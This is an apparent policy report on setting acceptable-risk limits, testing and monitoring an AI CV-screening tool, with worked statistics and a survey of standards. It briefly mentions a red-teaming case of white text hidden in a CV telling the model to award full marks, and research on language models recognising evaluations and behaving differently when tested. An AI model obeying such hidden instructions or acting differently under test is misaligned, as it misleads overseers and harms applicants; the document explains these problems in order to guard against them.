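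Even guidance written specifically for AI recruitment tools does not set a limit on acceptable risk. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment tools built on another company's model. The checklist includes a question about how the provider defines acceptable residual risk. Punzi and colleagues also warn that a provider may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, in which case it may have a limit but no reliable estimate of the risk to compare with it.

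### NIST's refusal to prescribe a tolerance

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. NIST reasons that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the context and the use, and that it is influenced by laws, industry norms and an organisation's own priorities, all of which change over time. The organisation determines and documents its tolerance under the framework's Map function, and matches its risk management effort to that tolerance under the Govern function.

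An auditor can check that an employer has written down its risk tolerance, but a statement as vague as "we accept a moderate level of error in screening" would pass. The European draft is stricter here because it calls for objective criteria tied to harm to people.

NIST does set one limit, which is that an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system if severe harm is happening or imminent, or if a catastrophic risk is present, until it can manage the risk. This limit is useful for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but it applies to a CV tool only if someone considers 80 lost opportunities a month severe.

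The framework also has a gap in how it treats residual risk. Under one Manage subcategory, firms should document the negative residual risks to "downstream acquirers" and end users. The employer is an acquirer and its recruiters are end users, but the applicants are neither, so a vendor could complete this item without mentioning them.

### Two limits for the same tool

Suppose the vendor sets an overall limit on wrong rejections of 0.5% of applicants each month. In a month with 20,000 applicants, the limit is 100. The tool wrongly rejects 80, so it passes.

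Now suppose that 2,000 of the applicants belong to one ethnic minority and that the tool wrongly rejects 18 of them, or 0.9%. The other 62 wrong rejections fall on 18,000 people, a rate of 0.34%. A more careful vendor might add a group limit that no group's rate may exceed 1.25 times the overall rate. The overall rate this month is 0.4%, so the group limit is 0.5%, and the tool fails because the minority's rate is 0.9%.

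| Limit the vendor chose | What it allows this month | What the tool did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate at most 0.5% | 100 of 20,000 | 80 | Pass |
| No group above 1.25 times the overall rate | 10 of the 2,000 in this group | 18 | Fail |
| Overall rate at most 5% | 1,000 of 20,000 | 80 | Pass |

Each of these limits is measurable, and the vendor can set it in advance and test it against records. Any of them could satisfy a standard that requires only that a vendor set criteria, so two vendors with identical tools could reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable and both conform.

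How a limit is defined matters as much as the number. Reducing the group's wrong rejections from 18 to 10 wouldn't be enough to pass, because that would also lower the overall rate, and the cap with it. If the other 62 wrong rejections stay the same, the group's must fall to 8. The overall rate would then be 0.35%, the cap about 0.44% and the group's rate 0.4%.

A tool can also meet the group limit by getting worse for everyone else. If it wrongly rejected 126 of the other 18,000 applicants, the overall rate would rise to 0.72%. The minority's 0.9% would then be exactly 1.25 times the overall rate, so the tool would pass, even though it had wrongly rejected 64 more people and helped nobody. The overall limit prevents this because the total of 144 wrong rejections exceeds the maximum of 100. A vendor that cares about both total errors and fairness therefore needs both limits.

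### Risk tiers and capability thresholds for frontier models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have to set limits for harms that, unlike wrong rejections, they can't count every month. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to set these limits. The Code is voluntary, and the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter doesn't cover the recruitment vendor, but it may cover the developer whose model the vendor licenses.

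A developer that signs the Code writes a safety framework that states and justifies its "systemic risk acceptance criteria". These are mostly risk tiers, which are levels of capability. For biological weapons, a developer might place a model in the lowest tier if it helps no more than a textbook, in the next if it speeds up a trained biologist, and in the highest if it lets a novice make a known pathogen. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must define measurable tiers in advance, which prevents it from adjusting its tolerance just before a release.

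Before putting a model on the market, the developer identifies its systemic risks, analyses them and compares them with the criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the result determines whether the developer proceeds with developing, releasing or using the model. The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, and state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed. A developer may answer that they have no influence.

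The developer therefore sets the threshold and can change it, but the Code requires every update to have a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The developer must also send the unredacted text to the Commission's AI Office within five business days and reassess its framework at least every 12 months. Inside the company, Commitment 8 divides the work into risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). An auditor can check that named people hold these roles.

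OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in the first area if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A group of OpenAI staff advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule that decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

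Companies have changed their own rules. In the same version, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) removed a promise to pause training if the company's safeguards weren't ready. The Code limits this freedom by requiring every signatory to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation, although each signatory still decides how much manipulation risk is acceptable. In July 2026, OpenAI set out how its practices line up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

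A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so it isn't quite a limit on risk, which also depends on who can use the model and what stops them from misusing it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticises developers' practice before the Code, saying they typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. A model that crosses OpenAI's High threshold must have safeguards added, but it isn't automatically unacceptable. The decision about acceptable risk comes later, when someone judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. An auditor can check whether a model has crossed the threshold far more easily than whether its safeguards are sufficient.

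METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a template framework that is based mainly on the Code and includes risk tiers. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a developer could complete every section and still be running an unacceptable risk.

### Can a firm pass by aiming low?

Suppose one recruitment vendor sets its limit at 0.5%, but its tool wrongly rejects 0.6% of applicants, or 120 a month. It fails its own test and has to pay for improvements. A rival sets its limit at 5%, wrongly rejects 3%, or 600 a month, and passes. If customers see only that the rival "meets its risk acceptability criteria", the rival has the better sales pitch and lower costs, and the careful vendor has a reason to loosen its limit next year. Fixing limits in advance doesn't prevent this, because a vendor can still choose a lenient one,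 as the rival did.

In 2025, CSET reported that frontier developers' thresholds for acceptable risk appeared to be "almost universally undefined". It warned that commercial interests could make a company less cautious when deciding whether to release a model.

Uses of AI differ too much for a common limit to cover them all. An error rate that would be fine for a tool that suggests extra candidates could be intolerable in one that rejects people. This is a much less convincing defence of self-set criteria for a single, narrow use such as CV screening, because US agencies have applied the same four-fifths rule to very different jobs.

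A better reason for leaving the number out is that choosing it is a political decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that neither the AI Act nor its technical standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions in the Act's requirements, and that civil society groups faced prohibitive barriers to taking part in standardisation. If engineers on a committee wrote "0.5%" into prEN 18228, they would be deciding on society's behalf how many people an employer may wrongly turn away. But under the present draft the vendor decides, even though it has less of a mandate than the committee and would benefit more from a lenient limit.

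Defenders also reply that regulators can review the criteria. Regulators have begun to do this for frontier models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Office enforces the rules against definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, that wouldn't force developers to make particular choices.

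An authority that finds a limit of 5% in the recruitment vendor's file can ask for reasons, but it has no official number to compare the limit with. Review therefore catches a missing or absurd criterion more reliably than a merely lenient one. If vendors had to publish their limits, the authority or a customer could at least show that 5% was ten times the usual figure.

The authority can also cite Article 9(5) of the AI Act, which requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, whatever limit they have set. A vendor with a 5% limit and a 0.4% error rate must still reduce its errors if a better way of reading foreign qualifications is available.

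During the negotiations on the Act, Parliament proposed adding reasonableness and proportionality to this judgement. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers could then weigh a measure's cost against the reduction in risk, as courts do in negligence cases. Suppose recruiters took a second look at 2,000 borderline CVs a month, at three minutes each. That would take 100 hours and, at £25 an hour, cost £2,500. If it saved 40 of the 80 wrongly rejected applicants, the cost would be £62.50 per person, and a vendor or employer that declined to pay would have trouble calling the remaining risk acceptable. An auditor could check that calculation even if no one had set a universal limit.

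### The comparison with medical devices

Medical device regulation offers the strongest precedent for letting companies set their own risk criteria. ISO 14971 (2019), the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable levels. The European draft uses the same sentence, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Under ISO 14971, top management sets a policy for the criteria, and the manufacturer writes them into a plan. The manufacturer may still accept a residual risk that exceeds the criteria if further controls aren't practicable and the medical benefits outweigh the risk. People trust pacemakers and infusion pumps made under this system, so self-set criteria can work.

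But a pacemaker manufacturer faces constraints that a recruitment vendor doesn't. Other standards set many of the numerical limits. IEC 60601-1, on the safety of medical electrical equipment, limits leakage current through a part in direct contact with the heart to 10 microamperes in normal use. In the EU, an independent body also examines the manufacturer's documents before a pacemaker goes on sale. The AI Act lets providers of recruitment tools assess their own conformity. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers' criticism that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

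The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. A patient with a pacemaker bears the risk and gets the benefit, and has usually agreed to the operation. With a recruitment tool, the employer saves the 1,000 hours while the applicant risks losing the job, often without knowing that software was involved. Weighing benefits against risks is harder to defend when they fall on different people. The medical precedent shows that criteria a manufacturer sets for itself can work alongside numerical limits and outside review, but the recruitment vendor is subject to neither.

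### Can a limit apply to a fundamental right?

Some critics object to setting any acceptable level of risk to rights. They argue that a right protects each person, so a firm can't satisfy it by violating it only rarely. On this view, a limit of 0.5% would allow the vendor to wrong 100 people a month. Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that violations of rights are also harder to quantify than physical harm. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, from an online forum on standards, Prinzie uses the example of a wrongly rejected student to point out that no method exists for setting an acceptable residual risk to rights.

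Annex C of prEN 18228 addresses this problem by describing how the protection of rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The draft's definitions separate absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, with which the law permits interference under certain conditions. They also distinguish the rights that private firms have a legal responsibility to protect from those that bind only the state, which matters to a vendor that sells to both city councils and private employers. Like Annex D, Annex C is informative, so a vendor can ignore it and still conform to the standard.

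Setting an acceptable percentage of violations makes no sense for an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured. The rights most at stake in recruitment, equal treatment and privacy, call for a legal test rather than a percentage threshold. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limitation must be necessary and must genuinely serve a general interest or protect other people's rights, as the EU's data protection supervisor explains (EDPS, 2019). Under discrimination law, an employer can almost never justify a tool that marks women down because they are women, so a rule allowing this for 0.5% of female applicants would be planning for unlawful discrimination. If the tool marks down career gaps, which are more common among women, the employer may be able to defend the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

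The objection goes too far, though, if it rules out using probabilities at all. Human recruiters discriminate too, and no hiring method is guaranteed never to treat anyone unlawfully, so requiring zero probability would exclude every method. Road engineers accept that some people will die on a new motorway, but that doesn't permit drivers to kill a certain number of pedestrians a year. Similarly, a vendor can use a limit to decide whether its tool is good enough to sell, as long as it doesn't use the limit as a defence against people the tool treats unlawfully.

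The vendor's file can contain both kinds of rule. One might forbid the tool to use sex or ethnicity in scoring, without setting a percentage. The group limit of 1.25 could then trigger an investigation. When the minority's rate reaches 0.9%, the vendor has to find the cause and either remove it or show that the law allows it. A rate of 0.4% doesn't trigger an investigation, but a rejected applicant can still complain and win.

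## Evaluation: what a test result can show

A vendor that limits wrong rejections to 0.5% of applicants needs evidence that its tool stays within that limit. The vendor can test the tool on CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged, and count how many good ones the tool rejects. The strength of this evidence depends on how many CVs the vendor used, where they came from, and whether the recruiters judged them well.

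### Testing and related terms

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an outline that NIST wants to develop into a full draft and submit, through a US committee, to SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. It defines "evaluation" broadly, as any documented judgement of whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one method of evaluation, and NIST's definition of it requires a measurable characteristic and a repeatable procedure.

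| Activity | What it establishes | Example with the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The value of a measurable property | The vendor runs 600 judged CVs through one version and counts wrong rejections |
| Verification | Whether the system meets its specification | The contract lists five file formats, and the vendor confirms that the tool reads them all |
| Validation | Whether the system suits its intended use | The employer checks that the people it hires through the tool can do the job |
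| Benchmarking | A score on a fixed set of tasks, for comparison | Five vendors' tools score the same 1,000 CVs |
| Red teaming | Ways to make the system fail | Testers hide white text in a CV that tells the model to give it full marks |
| Uplift study | The difference that using AI makes to what people achieve | Half of a group of recruiters work with the tool and half without |

A tool can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a hiring tool may perfectly meet a specification to rank applicants by their similarity to current staff and still pick poor candidates. NIST points out that validation requires knowledge of the user and the context, so a vendor can verify its tool on its own but needs the employer's help to validate it.

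Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense. Their "validation data" are examples for tuning a model during development, and the EU AI Act defines the phrase in much the same way. A vendor that says it "validated the tool on 5,000 CVs" may therefore mean that it adjusted the tool until it did well on those CVs, which is poor evidence of how it will do on others.

"Red teaming" has several definitions too. NIST's (2025) report on a pilot of its programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts defines it as checking whether an application keeps to its guardrails when human testers attack or stress it. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, describes it in the best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026)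 as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities, which testers can partly automate.

NIST and CISA define red-teaming differently, so a contract should specify who attacks the tool, by what means and for how long. If it says only that the vendor shall "red-team the tool every year", the vendor's own staff could attack it by hand, which would satisfy NIST's wording but not CISA's. Automated attacks alone would fall short of NIST's wording, even if an outside firm ran them and so satisfied CISA's.

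The term "evaluation" has no settled definition. NAAIMES uses it for a set of tasks that testers give to a model, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking for comments in August 2026 on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### How many tests are enough?

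Suppose the tool wrongly rejects a share *p* of all applicants. The chance of no wrong rejections in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 300 tests, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tool that fails 1% of the time or more would therefore pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty. This is what it means for such a result to support a failure rate below 1% "at 95% confidence". The rule of three approximates this upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of failure-free tests.

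Supporting the vendor's limit of 0.5% takes 598 tests without a failure. At three minutes a CV and £25 an hour, recruiters could judge 600 CVs for £750. The same method is impractical for very rare failures. A developer would need three million tests without a failure to show that its model causes a given disaster in fewer than one in a million uses.

A tool that meets the limit can also fail a test that requires 600 results without a failure. The tool in the example wrongly rejects 0.4% of applicants, so it has only a 9% chance of passing. Failing wouldn't show that it breaks the limit. If the vendor instead allows failures and counts them, it needs about 14,000 tests with 56 failures (0.4%) to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%. Those tests would take recruiters 700 hours and cost £17,500. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of tests and the confidence level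 as well as the failure rate. A rate of 0.4% could come from two failures in 500 CVs, which is too small a sample to show that the true rate is below 0.5%.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. If the vendor makes ten versions of each of 60 CVs by changing the name and the font, it has 600 files, but the ten versions of a CV may well pass or fail together. In the worst case it has only 60 independent tests, and a clean run supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. A claim about a subgroup also rests on fewer tests. If 10% of 600 independent CVs come from one ethnic minority, a clean run supports a claim of "below 0.5%" for applicants as a whole but only "below 5%" for the minority.

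The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose all of the tool's wrong rejections come from career gaps, which one applicant in ten has. If the vendor tested only CVs from recent graduates with no gaps, the tool would pass 600 tests, or 60,000, and still wrongly reject 80 people a month at the employer. More of these tests would give a more precise error rate for applicants without gaps, but not for the employer's applicants as a whole. The vendor should draw its test CVs at random from the employer's past applications, or at least from those of similar employers, and draw a new sample when the mix of applicants changes.

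A vendor can also repeat the test until its tool passes. A tool with a failure rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing the 600-CV test by luck. If the vendor draws ten fresh samples and reports only the best, the chance rises to 40%. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which the testers document and approve the experiments before they start work on the model. It also recommends that testers tune their prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With that split, a vendor that wants 600 CVs for the final test needs 2,000 to 3,000 in total.

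### Two kinds of accuracy

A benchmark score can measure how well a system does on the items in the test, or estimate how well it would do on similar items that the testers didn't include. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the report AI 800-3, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

Suppose a tester gives the tool 100 CVs, ten times each, and it judges 80 of them correctly every time and 20 wrongly every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no visible uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. If the 100 CVs are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its generalised accuracy is about 72% to 88%, and only more CVs would narrow it. If the tool's answers varied from run to run, repeating the runs would also narrow the interval.

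An employer almost always wants to know the generalised accuracy, since it will never receive those 100 CVs again. But NIST found that evaluators often report one figure without saying which accuracy they mean. It also found that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own items even when the evidence doesn't support a difference on similar items, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool beat a rival's on a benchmark when an employer had no good reason to expect better results from it.

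NIST proposes using a generalised linear mixed model, a method long used in other fields. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal the AI model's ability plus the question's easiness. Analysts estimate both from all the results together, treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three well-known benchmarks. When the method's assumptions held, its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower uncertainty intervals.

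The method can also show differences that an average hides. The models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical statements are valid. They were less consistent on the logic tasks when answering the same question again, while their results on the tables varied more from one question to another. For the recruitment tool, the first pattern would mean that the same CV might pass one time and fail the next, and the second that the tool reliably misreads certain CVs. The employer would have to fix these faults in different ways.

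### What the published documents ask for

ISO and IEC's main work on testing AI is the 42119 series. Part 2, a technical specification published in 2025, gives an overview of testing AI systems and builds on the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series for testing ordinary software. Parts on verification and validation analysis, red teaming, and systems that generate text from prompts were still in draft at the end of 2025.

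ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) extends ISO's general model of software quality with characteristics that matter for AI, such as robustness, transparency, and whether a user can control the system or step in. Under the standard, a machine-learning system isn't expected to give correct results every time, so evaluators have to measure how often it is right. An auditor can use the standard as a list of properties to ask about, but it sets no minimum for any of them. ISO and IEC have begun to revise it.

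NIST AI 800-2 gives practical advice on benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes guidance in three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST published the initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The NAAIMES document from July builds on this guidance and still cites the initial draft.

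NAAIMES is the better guide to what an auditor could ask to see. Testers should keep the full logs, including the system's inputs and outputs, and record the model version, the company that served it, the version of the test code and all the settings. These details matter because nominally the same model can have different capabilities depending on which company serves it. Outputs can also vary between runs, even at a setting meant to remove randomness, so a second tester who follows the procedure exactly may get slightly different scores. A contract should therefore allow for a stated margin instead of requiring an identical result.

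| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Published in 2023, under revision |
| NIST zero draft | Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Outline from 2025, meant for SC 42 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Initial draft, January 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical models for evaluation | Published in February 2026 |
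| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | How to design an evaluation for one's own system | Draft, August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

None of these documents sets a pass mark for a tool that screens CVs. TEVV-Athlon leaves the most to each organisation, which builds its own assessment in four stages from its own objectives.

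NIST has also begun to run tests itself. In July 2026, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform where outside organisations can submit models or data (NIST, 2026). NIST keeps the test data hidden so that developers can't train on them, and plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. AITE started with three tests and the results of one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST also says there that it endorses no product, and warns that scores should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. For example, a language model's good score in genomics would not be evidence that it reads CVs well.

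### Does AI help people do more?

A benchmark measures an AI system alone, so it doesn't show what people can do with the system's help. An employer buying a tool for its recruiters needs to know this, as does a government worried about biological weapons. Uplift studies measure it by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't. NAAIMES describes the baseline as the status quo, such as an internet search. In the most rigorous design, researchers randomly assign people to the two groups, so that the AI is the only systematic difference between them.

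The NIST draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* covers an area that badly needs good practice, because studying people is expensive and small groups give imprecise results. Suppose 12 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 8 of 20 complete it without. The apparent uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +50, so the model may have lowered the success rate or raised it greatly. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 10 to 30 points.

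An uplift study also needs a fair comparison group. If recruiters without the tool have to read 500 CVs in a day and those with it read 50, the study measures the effect of tiredness as well as the effect of the tool. The result depends on the participants' skills, so a developer can't use a study of novices to show that its model doesn't help experts.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

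Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define that concept before testing, justify their tasks and metrics, and state what they have left out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread weaknesses, including vague definitions of the ability under test.

For a hiring tool, even "accuracy" is ambiguous. Suppose recruiters would have passed 4,000 of the 20,000 applicants. The tool passes 4,440, of whom 3,920 are among those 4,000, so it wrongly rejects 80 people and wrongly passes 520. The vendor can correctly describe the result in any of these ways:

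- it judges 97% of applicants correctly;
- it finds 98% of the good ones (its recall);
- 88% of those it passes are good (its precision);
- it wrongly rejects 0.4% of all applicants, or 2% of the good ones.

NAAIMES illustrates this choice with hiring, where one business may care most about finding every good candidate and another about filtering out weak ones. Applicants care about recall. A tool that passed 3,000 of the good applicants and nobody else would satisfy a contract requiring "95% accuracy", even though it rejected 1,000 people who should have passed.

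The deeper problem is that a test that counts disagreements with recruiters measures how well the tool imitates their judgement. If recruiters mark down career gaps, the tool scores better by doing the same. To measure whether the tool finds people who can do the job, the employer would have to follow up the people it hired, and it still wouldn't know how those it rejected would have done.

The type of test can change the result too. In its 2025 pilot, NIST rated applications on a ten-point scale, where a higher score meant more risk to validity and reliability. A meal planner scored 6.30 on prewritten prompts, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 with ordinary users. An application meant to discuss television series without spoilers scored 2.29 on prewritten prompts but 4.29 with ordinary users. Testing with prewritten prompts alone would have overstated the meal planner's risk with ordinary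 users and understated the other application's. When asked whether an application had broken a guardrail, human annotators also couldn't tell in 111 of 741 answers (15%).

### Models that recognise a test

A test result applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A language model can recognise a test without anyone programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

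NAAIMES warns that a model's behaviour may change when it picks up cues that it is being tested, and that it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Using a larger sample of artificial cases doesn't solve this problem. If a model made no errors on CVs it recognised as artificial but wrongly rejected 0.6% of real applicants, the vendor could test it on a million artificial CVs without finding the fault. Real past applications, kept in their original formats and with the applicants' privacy protected, would be harder to recognise as a test than CVs that list invented universities.

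### Published results

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chatbots give hazardous answers. Version 1.0 (December 2024) has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones, across 12 categories of hazard. Other AI models judge the answers. A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. The other four grades compare its violation rate with that of a reference system. "Very Good", for example, means a rate less than half the reference system's. No system earned "Excellent" in the first results.

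Anyone can run the practice prompts, but only MLCommons can reproduce an official grade, because it keeps the other prompts hidden. The grades have fixed cut-offs, but a buyer or regulator has to decide which grade counts as a pass. The grades are also of little use for judging a recruitment tool, since a model could refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still misread an applicant's foreign degree.

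Singapore took the opposite approach in its Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025. The AI Verify Foundation and the country's media regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms, and each pair designed tests for one real application. Participants often had to create their own test data, and they found that people needed to check AI judges carefully. The organisers then opened a standing sandbox for the same kind of work. These tests are closer to real use than AILuminate's, but they have no common pass mark, and another tester would need the deployer's data to repeat them.

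### The case for standard tests

Some specialists doubt that standard tests are worth having. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026), a risk adviser, praises NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework for not listing tests that every system must pass. Marks fears that firms will aim for acceptable scores and forget why they chose the measurements. In car safety, for example, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2016 tested seven small SUVs that had good ratings for a crash on the driver's side. Only one protected the front passenger equally well, apparently because the standard test had covered only the driver.

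But drivers were safer than before, and the institute could expose the gap by running the same crash on the other side. Tests that each firm designs for itself are at least as easy to game, since a vendor can choose the CVs its tool handles best. An employer also can't use them to compare five vendors.

A fixed test is particularly useful when a model changes. Between March and April, the share of women who cleared the recruitment tool's cut-off fell from 20% to 18%. Different women applied in the two months, so the drop could have come from the model update or from the change in applicants. The employer could have run the same CVs through both versions before accepting the update. A drop in that test would probably have come from the update, because the applicants would have been identical.

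Standard tests are best suited to narrow uses with many similar buyers. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, joined 17 other organisations in asking NIST to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, including housing and lending. CV screening would also suit a benchmark of its own. An independent body could keep a hidden set of several thousand real, anonymised CVs, replace some each year and publish every tool's recall for each group of applicants. Employers could then set different limits using the same measurement.

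## Monitoring a system after it goes into use

A test before release covers one version of a tool on one set of CVs. Afterwards, the developer updates the model, the employer advertises in new places, and recruiters change their minds about what makes a good applicant. Someone has to measure the tool while it is in use to find out how these changes affect applicants. Most documents call this monitoring, and people often ask for it to be "continuous" without saying how many decisions a firm has to check, how often, or which results should worry it.

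### What counts as monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, defines monitoring as any measurement, which may be continuous, of a system that is at least partly in operation, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the system and whatever interacts directly with it, but not wider matters such as how many firms adopt AI. It is broad enough that an employer that read its complaints inbox once a year would be monitoring. That suits a survey of a whole field, but an auditor would struggle to fail anyone under it.

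Several narrower activities are easy to confuse with monitoring or with each other:

| Activity | What it involves | With the recruitment tool, or in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically | The tool stores each score, the cut-off and its own version number |
| Monitoring | Someone measures the system in use, from logs or other evidence | The employer compares women's and men's pass rates each month |
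| Periodic re-testing | Someone repeats a fixed test at intervals or after a change | The vendor runs the same 600 CVs through every new version |
| Post-market monitoring | A provider collects and analyses data on its product after sale, as EU law requires | The vendor gathers error reports from its fifty customers |
| Ongoing model monitoring | A bank checks whether a model still performs as it expected | A bank compares predicted loan defaults with actual ones |

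Logging counts as monitoring only if someone reads the logs. Re-testing a tool on the same CVs isolates changes in the tool. Monitoring, by contrast, uses current applicants, so it also picks up changes in the applicants, and separating the two kinds of change takes further work.

Monitoring is mainly meant to catch drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how its outputs relate to the truth. If the employer starts advertising abroad and the share of applicants with foreign qualifications rises from 10% to 30%, the inputs have drifted. Software can measure this change without anyone judging which applicants deserved to pass. But if recruiters come to value a new professional certificate that the tool ignores, more of the rejections will be wrong while the CVs and scores may look the same as last year, so only a person who reads the rejected CVs would notice.

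### A sample, an interval and an alarm

The tool records all 20,000 decisions a month, so the employer can calculate pass rates from all of them at almost no cost. It costs more to count errors, because experienced recruiters have to judge the CVs, so the employer will usually check a sample.

A company that checks 500 randomly chosen decisions a month can expect to find 2 errors if its tool wrongly rejects the usual 0.4% of applicants, and 4 if a model update doubles that rate to 0.8%. The actual number varies by chance from month to month and roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of finding exactly *k* errors when *λ* are expected is e^(−*λ*)*λ*^*k*/*k*!.

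If the employer investigates whenever it finds 5 or more errors in a month, it will get a false alarm in about 5% of normal months, when 2 errors are expected. That gives it a 48% chance of at least one false alarm in a normal year. When a fault doubles the expected number to 4, the employer will detect it in only about 37% of months. On average, the fault would last 2.7 months before the employer detected it, and the tool would wrongly reject about 215 more people than usual in that time.

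A different sample or alarm level changes these odds a great deal. The costs below assume three minutes a CV at £25 an hour.

| Decisions checked each month | Alarm at | False alarm in a normal month | Catches a doubling in a given month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 5 errors | 5% | 37% | £625 |
| 500 at random | 4 errors | 14% | 57% | £625 |
| 2,000 at random | 14 errors | 3% | 73% | £2,500 |
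| 5,000 at random | 28 errors | 5% | 98% | £6,250 |

The employer could detect a rise in errors more reliably for the same money if it knew where the errors were. If all 80 wrong rejections were among the 2,000 applicants with long career gaps, 500 CVs from that group would contain about 20 errors in a normal month and 40 if the error rate doubled. An alarm set at 28 errors would then work about as well as it does with 5,000 random CVs. But the employer would not detect a new fault affecting other applicants, such as an update that made the tool misread foreign degrees.

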